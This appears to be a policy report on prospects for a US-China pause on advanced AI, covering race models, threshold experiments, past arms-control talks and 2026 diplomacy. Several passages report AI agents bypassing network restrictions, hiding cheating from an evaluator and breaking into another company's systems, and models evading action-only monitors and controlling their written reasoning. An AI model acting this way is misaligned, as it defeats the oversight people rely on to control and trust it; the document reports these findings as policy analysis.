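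Or suppose safety doesn't improve, but the follower overtakes the leader and would have a 70% chance of winning a race. Racing is then worth 1.05 to the follower, so it wants to leave the agreement. The former leader strongly wants to stay, because racing is now worth only about 0.32 to it.

A shared fear of catastrophe would prevent the second breakdown. If the follower had also put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, racing would be worth only 0.74 to it even after it caught up. A shared fear would not prevent the first breakdown, because a follower that accepted the new safety method would still prefer the halt to a race it expected to lose. The two sides would therefore have to relax the rules together and keep the balance between them.

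Somebody would have to judge whether the method worked, and specialists already disagree about who carries the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous before they intervene, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. Miotti and Wasil admit that nobody can yet supply the ideal evidence, an account of how a system reaches its conclusions. A follower that wanted a permanent halt could insist on that evidence, and the leader, knowing this, might refuse to sign without an expiry date. An agreement between governments with different motives could therefore last as long as there was no good news about safety and the balance of power did not change, but it would probably not survive the first serious dispute about ending it.

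### What happens when nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much it matters that people know the threshold for a catastrophe. They put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged to buy a number of chips, but neither was binding.

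In ten groups, everyone knew that avoiding the catastrophe took 150 chips. Each student went home with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody bought any. Eight of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe, and each of the other two failed because one student gave far less than promised. Barrett and Dannenberg then made the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, and all ten groups succeeded. When they instead made the threshold uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, every group failed, as did the ten groups that faced both uncertainties.

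When only the threshold was uncertain, the students proposed an average target of 166 chips and together pledged 158, but bought only 77. Each student had a financial reason to hold back. If everyone buys 20 chips, the group is safe. A student who leaves out the ten expensive ones while the others buy all 20 gains €9.50 and raises the chance of losing €15 by only ten percentage points, an expected cost of €1.50. When the threshold is known, a student who withholds even one necessary chip loses the full €15.

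Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the level of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. A player who withholds one expensive chip (a game token) saves €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range R chips wide, withholding the chip raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, an expected loss of €15/R. Contributing it therefore pays when 15/R is more than 0.95, or when the range is less than 15.8 chips wide.

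| Threshold, in chips | Groups of ten that made themselves safe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break comes where the formula puts it, between a range of 10 chips and one of 20. (The figures in the top and bottom rows match those of 2012 so closely that they are probably the same sessions, so only the three middle rows should count as new evidence.)

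Governments would see each other's conduct over years and might learn more about the danger during that time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, included both features in a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Some groups had a target of $120, while others had an unknown target between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups with an unknown target got an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

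When groups knew the target, 90% of them gave at least $120, compared with 30% when they did not. A vague warning that the target lay between $84 and $156 raised this share to 40%, and a precise one that it lay between $108 and $132 raised it to 70%. With only ten groups in each condition, even the rise to 70% could be chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning gave the $132 that would have guaranteed safety.

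### From ten students to two states

If the results applied directly to AI, it wouldn't matter much if governments disagreed about whether a catastrophe would be terrible or merely very bad, but it would be disastrous if they didn't know the point at which it would begin.

Having fewer players should help, and the formula shows by how much. If the ten students merged into two blocs of five, each bloc would stand to lose €75 and would earn €0.25 from every chip, so leaving out an expensive chip would save it only €0.75. The dividing line would move from 15.8 chips to 75/0.75 = 100. Two blocs could therefore cope with the ranges of 20 and 30 chips, at which every group of ten failed, and would be just on the line for the widest range. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes a related point about China and the United States as polluters. A country so large that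 its own effort decides the outcome has a selfish reason to make that effort, if it is confident that enough others will too.

Other differences make cooperation on AI harder. A student who held back kept some money, whereas a state that goes further than agreed might win the race. The more a party can gain by cheating, the less uncertainty cooperation can survive. Either superpower could also cross the line alone. The proposed limits span a very wide range. Suppose the danger begins somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with each tenfold step equally likely to contain it. If a developer at the bottom of that range doubles its largest training run, the chance of crossing the line rises by about ten percentage points. That is a frightening risk, but the doubling would probably not cross the line, and the next one would look about as risky.

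The students also agreed on much more than governments do. They all knew that a threshold existed and what the odds were, and they watched the same computerised wheel spin to settle it. None of them suspected a competitor of inventing the catastrophe. Nobody can tell governments the odds for AI. In some experiments described in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, groups did worse when they didn't even know the odds, but in others this made no significant difference.

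The experiments are good evidence that a shared fear of catastrophe isn't enough by itself, since the students had that fear and still failed. They are poor evidence about how much uncertainty two governments could tolerate. They also included no inspectors and no way to punish cheating. Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold is known, the prospect of catastrophe is enough to enforce the agreement. Otherwise states have to enforce it themselves, and a limit they choose and police could substitute for a threshold nobody can locate.

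### Geneva, 1958

Rival states have asked their scientists for a common answer before. In the spring of 1958 Eisenhower and Khrushchev agreed to send experts to Geneva to work out whether anybody could detect a secret nuclear test. They did not ask the experts whether testing was harmful or should stop.

Delegations from four Western and four communist countries met on 1 July. They considered, one at a time, how to detect explosions from sound waves in the air, radioactive debris, shocks in the ground and radio pulses. Their joint report, finished by 21 August, described a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. The delegations expected it to detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Its main weakness was that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would look like underground explosions of about that size, and inspectors might have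 to visit the sites to be sure. The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban, and talks opened on 31 October.

For underground explosions, the experts had relied on a single American test from 1957. The United States carried out several more in October 1958, and the shocks were weaker than the experts had assumed. In January 1959, American negotiators told the Soviet side that the network would perform as promised only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, instead of five. Soviet negotiators were furious, because they had considered the question settled and the correction happened to favour the side that wanted more inspections. American physicists then calculated that a country could muffle the shock of a secret test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. A second meeting of experts in late 1959 ended with the two sides issuing separate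 conclusions. The treaty of 1963 did not cover underground tests.

The Geneva conference had some success because its question was narrow and physical. Chinese and American engineers could answer similar questions about a compute agreement, such as how many chips a state could hide, or how often a meter on a network cable would misclassify training as inference. They could start without agreeing that AI is dangerous. But the Geneva experts had no agreed way to revise their findings. New measurements looked like bad faith because nobody had decided in advance who would collect them or what would follow from them. AI moves much faster than seismology did, so a joint technical report might need correcting soon after it was delivered.

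### Panels and dialogues

Several bodies now try to give governments a common account of the danger itself, which the Geneva experts never attempted. Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which was published in January 2025. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and its contributors came from 33 countries. Scholefield and colleagues quote two researchers, Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who call shared scientific understanding a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. Such understanding may well be necessary, but it is not sufficient. Barrett and Dannenberg note that governments agreed in 2009 to keep warming below 2 °C, then pledged cuts that virtually guaranteed they would miss the target.

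The UN General Assembly set up its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, and its 40 members come from 37 countries. Ressa told reporters that the panel includes a finding only when there is broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel's *Preliminary Report*, from July 2026, warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. It also said that governments need clear evidence to act, but that by the time they have it, it may be too late.

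In September the UN panel published its brief on an incident from the previous summer. AI agents being tested at OpenAI had bypassed network restrictions, tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel treats this as one of the clearest real warnings yet of a route to loss of control. Because no human directed the individual steps, the incident supports the belief that building such systems is dangerous in itself. But the panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. A body that waits for broad consensus will tend not to say whether the danger is near or where it begins, which governments most need to know when deciding on a pause.

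Observers disagree even about how to interpret that one incident. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accuse the panel of presenting a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and of being opaque itself. Reddy, in The Indian Express, likewise blames badly designed testing environments for this and similar escapes. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel had already described neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it considered training methods that give agents goals of their own the graver concern. Which of the two a government emphasises affects whether it needs foreign partners, because if careless companies are the problem, it can deal with them in its own courts.

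Unofficial meetings can go further, because nobody there speaks for a government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023, including Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants signed a list of red lines. For example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or deceive its designers about its capabilities. The list defines where the danger begins by what a system does instead of how many operations went into it. That is probably a better definition than a number of FLOP, but inspectors can't count deceptions the way they can count chips. The signatures also show only that some eminent people in both countries are worried, and they don't oblige either government to act.

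### Why a rival's warnings carry little weight

A government may struggle to convince a rival of the danger just by saying what it fears, because both have a motive to exaggerate and both know it. A state that is behind would like the leader to slow down whether or not AI is dangerous, and a leader might like to freeze the race while it is ahead.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular danger is real, and then hears a warning from Beijing. It believes Beijing would be 90% likely to issue this warning if the danger were real and 80% likely if it weren't. By the rules of probability, Washington should raise its estimate to only 11%. The same warning from a source that was only 10% likely to give a false alarm would justify an estimate of 50%.

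A government's warning is more believable when giving it hurts that government's own interests. A government that reports how its own model deceived its testers embarrasses itself and may reveal a military weakness, which it is unlikely to do just to slow another country down. Sharing these reports would also help governments spot emerging patterns, since the UN panel notes that no single country sees enough incidents to identify them all. Reddy considers incident notification the most feasible step for Washington and Beijing.

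Disclosing strengths is riskier than disclosing failures. If each side listed its data centres and invited the other to check the list, both could better judge how close the other is to the dangerous models, and any compute agreement would need such lists anyway. But Barnett warns that states may have large numbers of AI chips at secret military sites and be unwilling to show them, so each side would wonder what the other had left off. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that telling a close rival how capable one's best model is can also speed up a race decided by small leads. It therefore makes sense to share information about failures early and withhold capability figures until an agreement requires them.

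Open research avoids the problem of trust, because anyone can repeat a published experiment. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a suspicious government can run the tests itself. But Reddy reports that Chinese officials have discussed restricting overseas access to their country's most advanced models. Barnett would also restrict research on better algorithms, open or not. Studies of how models fail seem much safer to share than studies of how to improve them, though one experiment can sometimes show both.

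### Can joint tests settle the argument?

If scientists from both countries tested the same model and watched it misbehave, neither government would have to rely on the other's word. Friendly countries already have the beginnings of such a system. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute said it had so far shared its results mainly inside government and with the companies. It also belongs to an international network on AI measurement and evaluation, whose members have been trying to work out what they agree on.

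The practical obstacles are larger between rivals. Scholefield and colleagues explain that the most thorough tests need access to a model's inner workings, and that an institute may get such access only to models developed in its own country. Each government would then have to accept the other's results. When they wrote in early 2025, China had no official national institute to exchange results with, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

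The tests are also weaker evidence than one might expect. A small change in how testers word a question can alter a model's score considerably, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's admission that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The tests don't reliably show danger either. Righetti points out that a model that can answer hard questions about biology won't necessarily help anyone make a bioweapon, though one that can't is unlikely to. He proposes working out what evidence would convince a sceptic and designing tests to produce it, such as a controlled trial of whether people without training get further towards a weapon when an AI helps them. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and it wouldn't test for loss of control, but a minister in either capital would find its result hard to dismiss.

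Meanwhile, AI models are becoming harder to monitor. Testers and automated monitors often rely on the reasoning a model writes as it works, which can reveal a plan to cheat before the model acts on it. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that newer models solve more of the hard problems without writing their reasoning down, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute's researchers told models to break out of weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. No other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they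 had anticipated.

Evidence from a joint test is easier to dispute when the teams can't read the model's reasoning. A readable plan to deceive them gives both teams the same text to examine. But if they see only that a file has disappeared, one team can call it sabotage and the other a bug, and each government will be inclined to believe its own team.

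## What do Washington and Beijing recognise today?

Officials in both capitals have said publicly that AI could escape human control, but acknowledging a risk commits a government to very little. A government accepts a limit only when it promises not to build something, or not to use it in a certain way. By December 2026 the two governments had acknowledged a good deal of risk but accepted very few limits, none of which restricted the building of AI.

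### Before 2026

Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, and that part of the danger came from the difficulty of controlling them. The declaration committed them to little beyond further research and meetings.

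American and Chinese officials held their first bilateral talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Washington think tank Brookings, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was still the two governments' only concrete understanding on AI as of July 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and the Geneva talks had not continued after the change of administration in Washington. The Lima statement limits the use of AI in nuclear decisions, but it does not restrict which models either government can train.

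### Beijing in May

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the delegations were discussing AI guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Bessent also said it was "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China, and that Beijing wanted to talk because the United States was ahead. The state newspaper China Daily reported that the two leaders had agreed to open a government dialogue (Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026).

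The last Trump-Xi talks on AI ended with nothing signed (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). By July, officials were preparing a first formal round of AI talks for September, with Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the talks to begin with basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

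### September in New York and Washington

On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The next day Bessent said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals, and common threats" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026), which comes close to asking for a shared threat assessment. The threats he listed included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

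On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also compared people who fear that AI will kill everyone to people who had warned about global warming. The leaders of more than 20 countries, mostly European, had just called for binding safety measures. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China supported the call.

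In the same speech Trump announced that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. He thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*. The change could cause misunderstanding, because researchers use *superintelligence* only for AI that far surpasses people, while in American documents the new term covers all AI, including ordinary chatbots. An American official who mentions "SI risks" is therefore not endorsing the fears of a group like MIRI.

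Xi said at the White House on 24 September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Before the meeting, Trump had written on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too.

Two days later each government published its list of results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts AI seventh. The two sides had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese list does not define an incident or mention chips or training.

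According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House published nearly the same wording, with "SI" in place of "AI", and added that the leaders had agreed to use the new term. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. Beijing said it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reported, but kept writing "AI".

Trump did not agree to slow American AI development. He told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States was ahead by a year or more, and that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because of this lead.

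Beijing spoke of the dialogue more warmly. On 28 September its Foreign Ministry called the bilateral talks an "important pathway", but it also asked for the UN to have a central role in setting global rules. Trump had rejected that role at the UN less than a week earlier.

China's commerce ministry described September's talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. This is an odd setting for AI safety, which is therefore negotiated alongside tariffs, and the two governments' trade truce expires in January. Trade negotiators do have their presidents' attention, but a dispute over minerals or soybeans could presumably end the AI talks as well.

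The incident channel existed only on paper in mid-November. Triolo told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to share. In the meantime, senior officials were contacting each other directly, according to people briefed on the preparations and quoted in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

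### New York and Shenzhen in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences. Sharing testing methods would be useful, but it falls well short of testing the same model together.

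Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to the Chinese account in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. At the summit, Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", but added that "we have to watch it".

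Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump went further. He told reporters, "Problem is, it may be too super," and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

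The two sides' accounts of the autumn overlap less than the friendly tone suggests.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | White House, in writing | Foreign Ministry, in writing |
| Shared use of "super intelligence" | White House, in writing | Beijing only "respects" the American wording |
| AI under human control | Bessent, in his November speech | Xi, in September and November |
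| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, to reporters | Xi called for coordination on safety risks |
| A human in every major military operation | Bessent, on television | Nothing in writing |

The military understanding would be the year's most definite limit, but VOA found no mention of it in either side's written statements. Neither government has explained how it would work or who would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major. Like the Lima statement, the understanding restricts what a machine may decide but leaves both countries free to build more capable machines.

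Trump's "joint guardrails" could in principle restrict building. They may not contradict his speeches against regulation, since those attack "globalist" schemes and he described the guardrails as something between "the two of us". A president who dislikes international bodies might still accept a deal with one rival, and MIRI's draft relies on American and Chinese inspectors. But this is a generous reading of a few sentences at a press briefing, and two months earlier he had said he wanted no new restraints at all.

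### What Beijing tells its own developers

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 gives the clearest official description of loss of control in either country's 2026 record. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it for Chinese companies. The framework names three dangers: AI that improves itself, models that deceive the people evaluating them, and models that break out of test environments. It also asks developers to check safety during training. All three dangers can arise before anyone sells or misuses a model, so the committee has in effect accepted that building some systems is dangerous in itself.

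However, the framework is non-binding guidance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that it gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to follow a model's training. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they apply only to companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China. They might not cover a laboratory that keeps a dangerous model it has trained for its own use, or one that only posts a model's weights online, since it is unclear whether that counts as offering a service to the public.

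Other Chinese officials have raised similar concerns. On 1 September the cyberspace regulator called for vigilance about leading models that get around sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. In July TC260 issued a practice guide on using AI agents safely, and in September it asked for comments on a second guide, on developing agents. These guides are not binding either.

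None of this has made Beijing receptive to a slowdown. On 14 September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about American calls to slow development and the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. The spokesman answered that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Zhao points out that the spokesman was responding to how the Americans had framed the issue, and that Beijing has not taken a position on any particular mechanism. The answer was still a rebuff, and Beijing's list of results from the September summit contains no counterproposal.

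### Chips, distillation and the wish to lead

A compute agreement would be about chips, the subject on which the two governments disagree most. Washington lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence, but nothing more powerful. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributes to their efforts to build their own chips.

Until November a Chinese company could also rent advanced American chips in a data centre abroad. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted this with a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule took effect on the day the two presidents met.

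China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing could resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had suspended the ban, but the suspension was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. According to the same article, Bessent's Treasury was among the departments that helped draft the latest curbs, so the official who wants a shared view of the danger also helps run the policy that Beijing resents most.

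The day before the rule came out, the United States and nine partners announced a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, in which they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. A Chinese spokeswoman replied that her government opposed closed and exclusive groups.

The two countries also disagree about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Chinese officials had defended the technique in July as standard practice, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Before the September summit, Aalok Mehta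 of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, listed distillation among the issues blocking cooperation. It also affects how an agreement should be designed, because if a follower can copy much of a leader's progress by distillation, counting its chips will underestimate what it can do.

Every export licence application gives Washington information about who uses which chips and where, which arguably helps prepare for a compute agreement. But only Washington receives this information, and the stated purpose of the controls is to keep China behind. A Chinese official who hears an American propose tracking chips for everyone's safety will naturally suspect another attempt to do that.

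The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, as Trump acknowledges ("if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves"). As Chinese factories take over more of the supply from TSMC, tracking new chips will depend more on Beijing's cooperation.

### Support inside the United States

In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow the pace at which they make their models more capable, Roytburg reported. His proposal would put independent evaluators inside the laboratories, with continuing access to training. Checkpoints would come into force when a model showed particular dangerous capabilities, regardless of how many operations went into training it.

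Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said the fears were overblown. Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" and said the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ.

The heads of leading companies rarely ask for restraint on their own products, and their doing so weakens the argument that no American government could persuade its companies to accept limits. But the bargain Amodei proposed is uneven, because his essay also asks Washington to block chip sales to China, restrict unauthorised distillation and prevent the theft of model weights. Combining these measures with restraint makes sense because a leader with a longer lead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken, but it also gives Beijing a reason to refuse. Zhao expects Beijing to judge any such proposal by its effect on the race as well as on safety.

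Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but they differ in how far they go beyond that.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
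| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model comes out |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a pause would require, because a government needs legal power over its companies before it can promise a rival that it will slow them down. But the act is still a draft with a single Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Some members of Congress want to go further, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

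The administration prefers voluntary arrangements. On 3 December its AI task force met six companies that had signed an accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to announce controls to stop their models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. So the White House treats models that exceed their permissions as a real problem, at least at home, but has chosen a milder remedy than any of the three proposals in Congress.

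### Set against the five beliefs

A pause motivated by fear of AI requires both governments to hold five beliefs. Statements from 2026 give a rough idea of how many each government holds.

| Belief | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe would strike both sides | Partly: Bessent speaks of common threats | Partly: Xi wants both countries to guard against AI's risks |
| Building the systems is itself dangerous | Divided: Bessent worries about uncontrollable agents, Trump spoke of a hoax | Yes, in guidance to developers |
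| The danger doesn't depend on who wins | No: Bessent calls the American lead the best defence | Unclear: Xi objects to one country dominating AI |
| The danger is near | No official date | No official date, but the regulator worries about current models |
| Roughly where it begins | No announced common threshold | No announced common threshold |

This is probably enough for an incident channel and some exchange of testing methods, which the two governments have agreed to try. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspects that September's modest results were close to the most the relationship would allow. Monitoring compute doesn't require much more agreement about the danger, but the two governments would have to discuss chips, which they left out of the September talks.

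The American belief that winning is the answer matters most for the prospects of a pause. Trump wrote in September, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" By Aarne and Petrie's formula, a leading country with an 80% chance of winning that values victory at three times the present situation will prefer restraint only if it sees at least a 58% chance of catastrophe. If it values victory at 1.5 times the present situation, the threshold falls to 17%. Trump could therefore take the warnings much more seriously than he did in September and still want to race.

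It is harder to explain why Beijing has not asked for a halt. In the same model, a follower with a 20% chance of winning should want one unless it values victory at more than five times what it has now. Chinese leaders may rate their chances higher than that. McGuire thinks that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. They may also expect a slowdown on American terms to keep them in second place, as a pause does in the model of Roussel and colleagues. Amodei's proposal could only strengthen that expectation. Both explanations may be true, and a few public remarks aren't enough to tell them apart.

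Each government also tends to treat the other's warnings of danger as a tactic. Bessent and Trump have both said that Beijing wants guardrails because it is losing, and Beijing's spokesman interpreted American calls for a slowdown as a threat narrative. If they believe this, one side's sincere fear would not reassure the other. But one American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks at the White House reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the most realistic use of the new dialogue is for each side to explain how it sees the risks.

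## When have accidents and near misses led states to agree?

When each government treats the other's warnings as a tactic, a frightening event might convince both that the danger is real. People who work on AI risk call such an event a warning shot, because it makes a much larger future danger credible to governments and the public. They usually cite Chernobyl as the precedent. States adopted two treaties five months after the reactor exploded, but neither requires anyone to build or run reactors more safely.

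### Windows that open and close

In a 1984 book, the American political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known account of how shocks change policy. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, summarise it as three streams that usually run separately. The problem stream holds the issues competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream holds the proposals that officials and outside experts have been working on. The politics stream covers elections, interest groups and the public mood, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that even a newly appointed judge can shift this stream.

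Occasionally, someone can connect the three during a short period called a policy window. The people who do this, called policy entrepreneurs, spend time and money showing that a proposal they already favour solves the problem that has suddenly drawn attention.

A proposal usually has to exist before the opportunity to adopt it arises. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain, attention often shifts to another problem before anyone has time to design a solution from scratch, and most opportunities pass unused.

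Kingdon was writing about the government of one country. A treaty between rivals needs a policy window in both countries at the same time, and both governments must accept much the same proposal. A shock that hits both countries may open the two windows together, but one may close before the other.

The theory is also rather loose. DeLeo and colleagues cite critics who complain that researchers use Kingdon's terms without keeping to his definitions. Thomas Birkland, who applied the idea to major accidents and natural disasters, concedes in *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process* that his early models included the features of the event but left out the state of policy and politics at the time.

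One attempt to apply this thinking to AI lists five conditions under which a shock tends to produce an international agreement: an established institution can bring states together and draft a text, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, political incentives favour cooperation, and a workable solution is ready.

### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operator mistakes melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but around 140,000 people left their homes. The United States reformed its nuclear regulator, and the nuclear industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants.

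No treaty followed, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which belongs to the UN system, began sending teams to review how power stations were run. The teams came only by invitation, and their reports were not binding. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), records that the United States tried from 1981 to 1984 to interest other countries in a convention on emergency help after a nuclear accident. Some of those countries were content with voluntary guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1984 and followed with guidelines on reporting accidents.

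The Chernobyl accident persuaded states to adopt two conventions on nuclear accidents. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not officially notify the IAEA for two days. By then fallout had reached much of Europe, and workers at a Swedish power station had detected it. In May the IAEA's governing board called for the two conventions. Government experts drafted them in less than four weeks that summer, working from existing guidelines, and states adopted them on 26 September. According to the IAEA, the convention on notification came into force on 27 October.

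The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to tell its neighbours "forthwith" about an accident if radioactive material may cross the border in amounts that matter for safety there. The state must give the time, place, likely cause and expected spread. It can leave the convention with a year's notice. The second convention sets out how states ask for help and send it.

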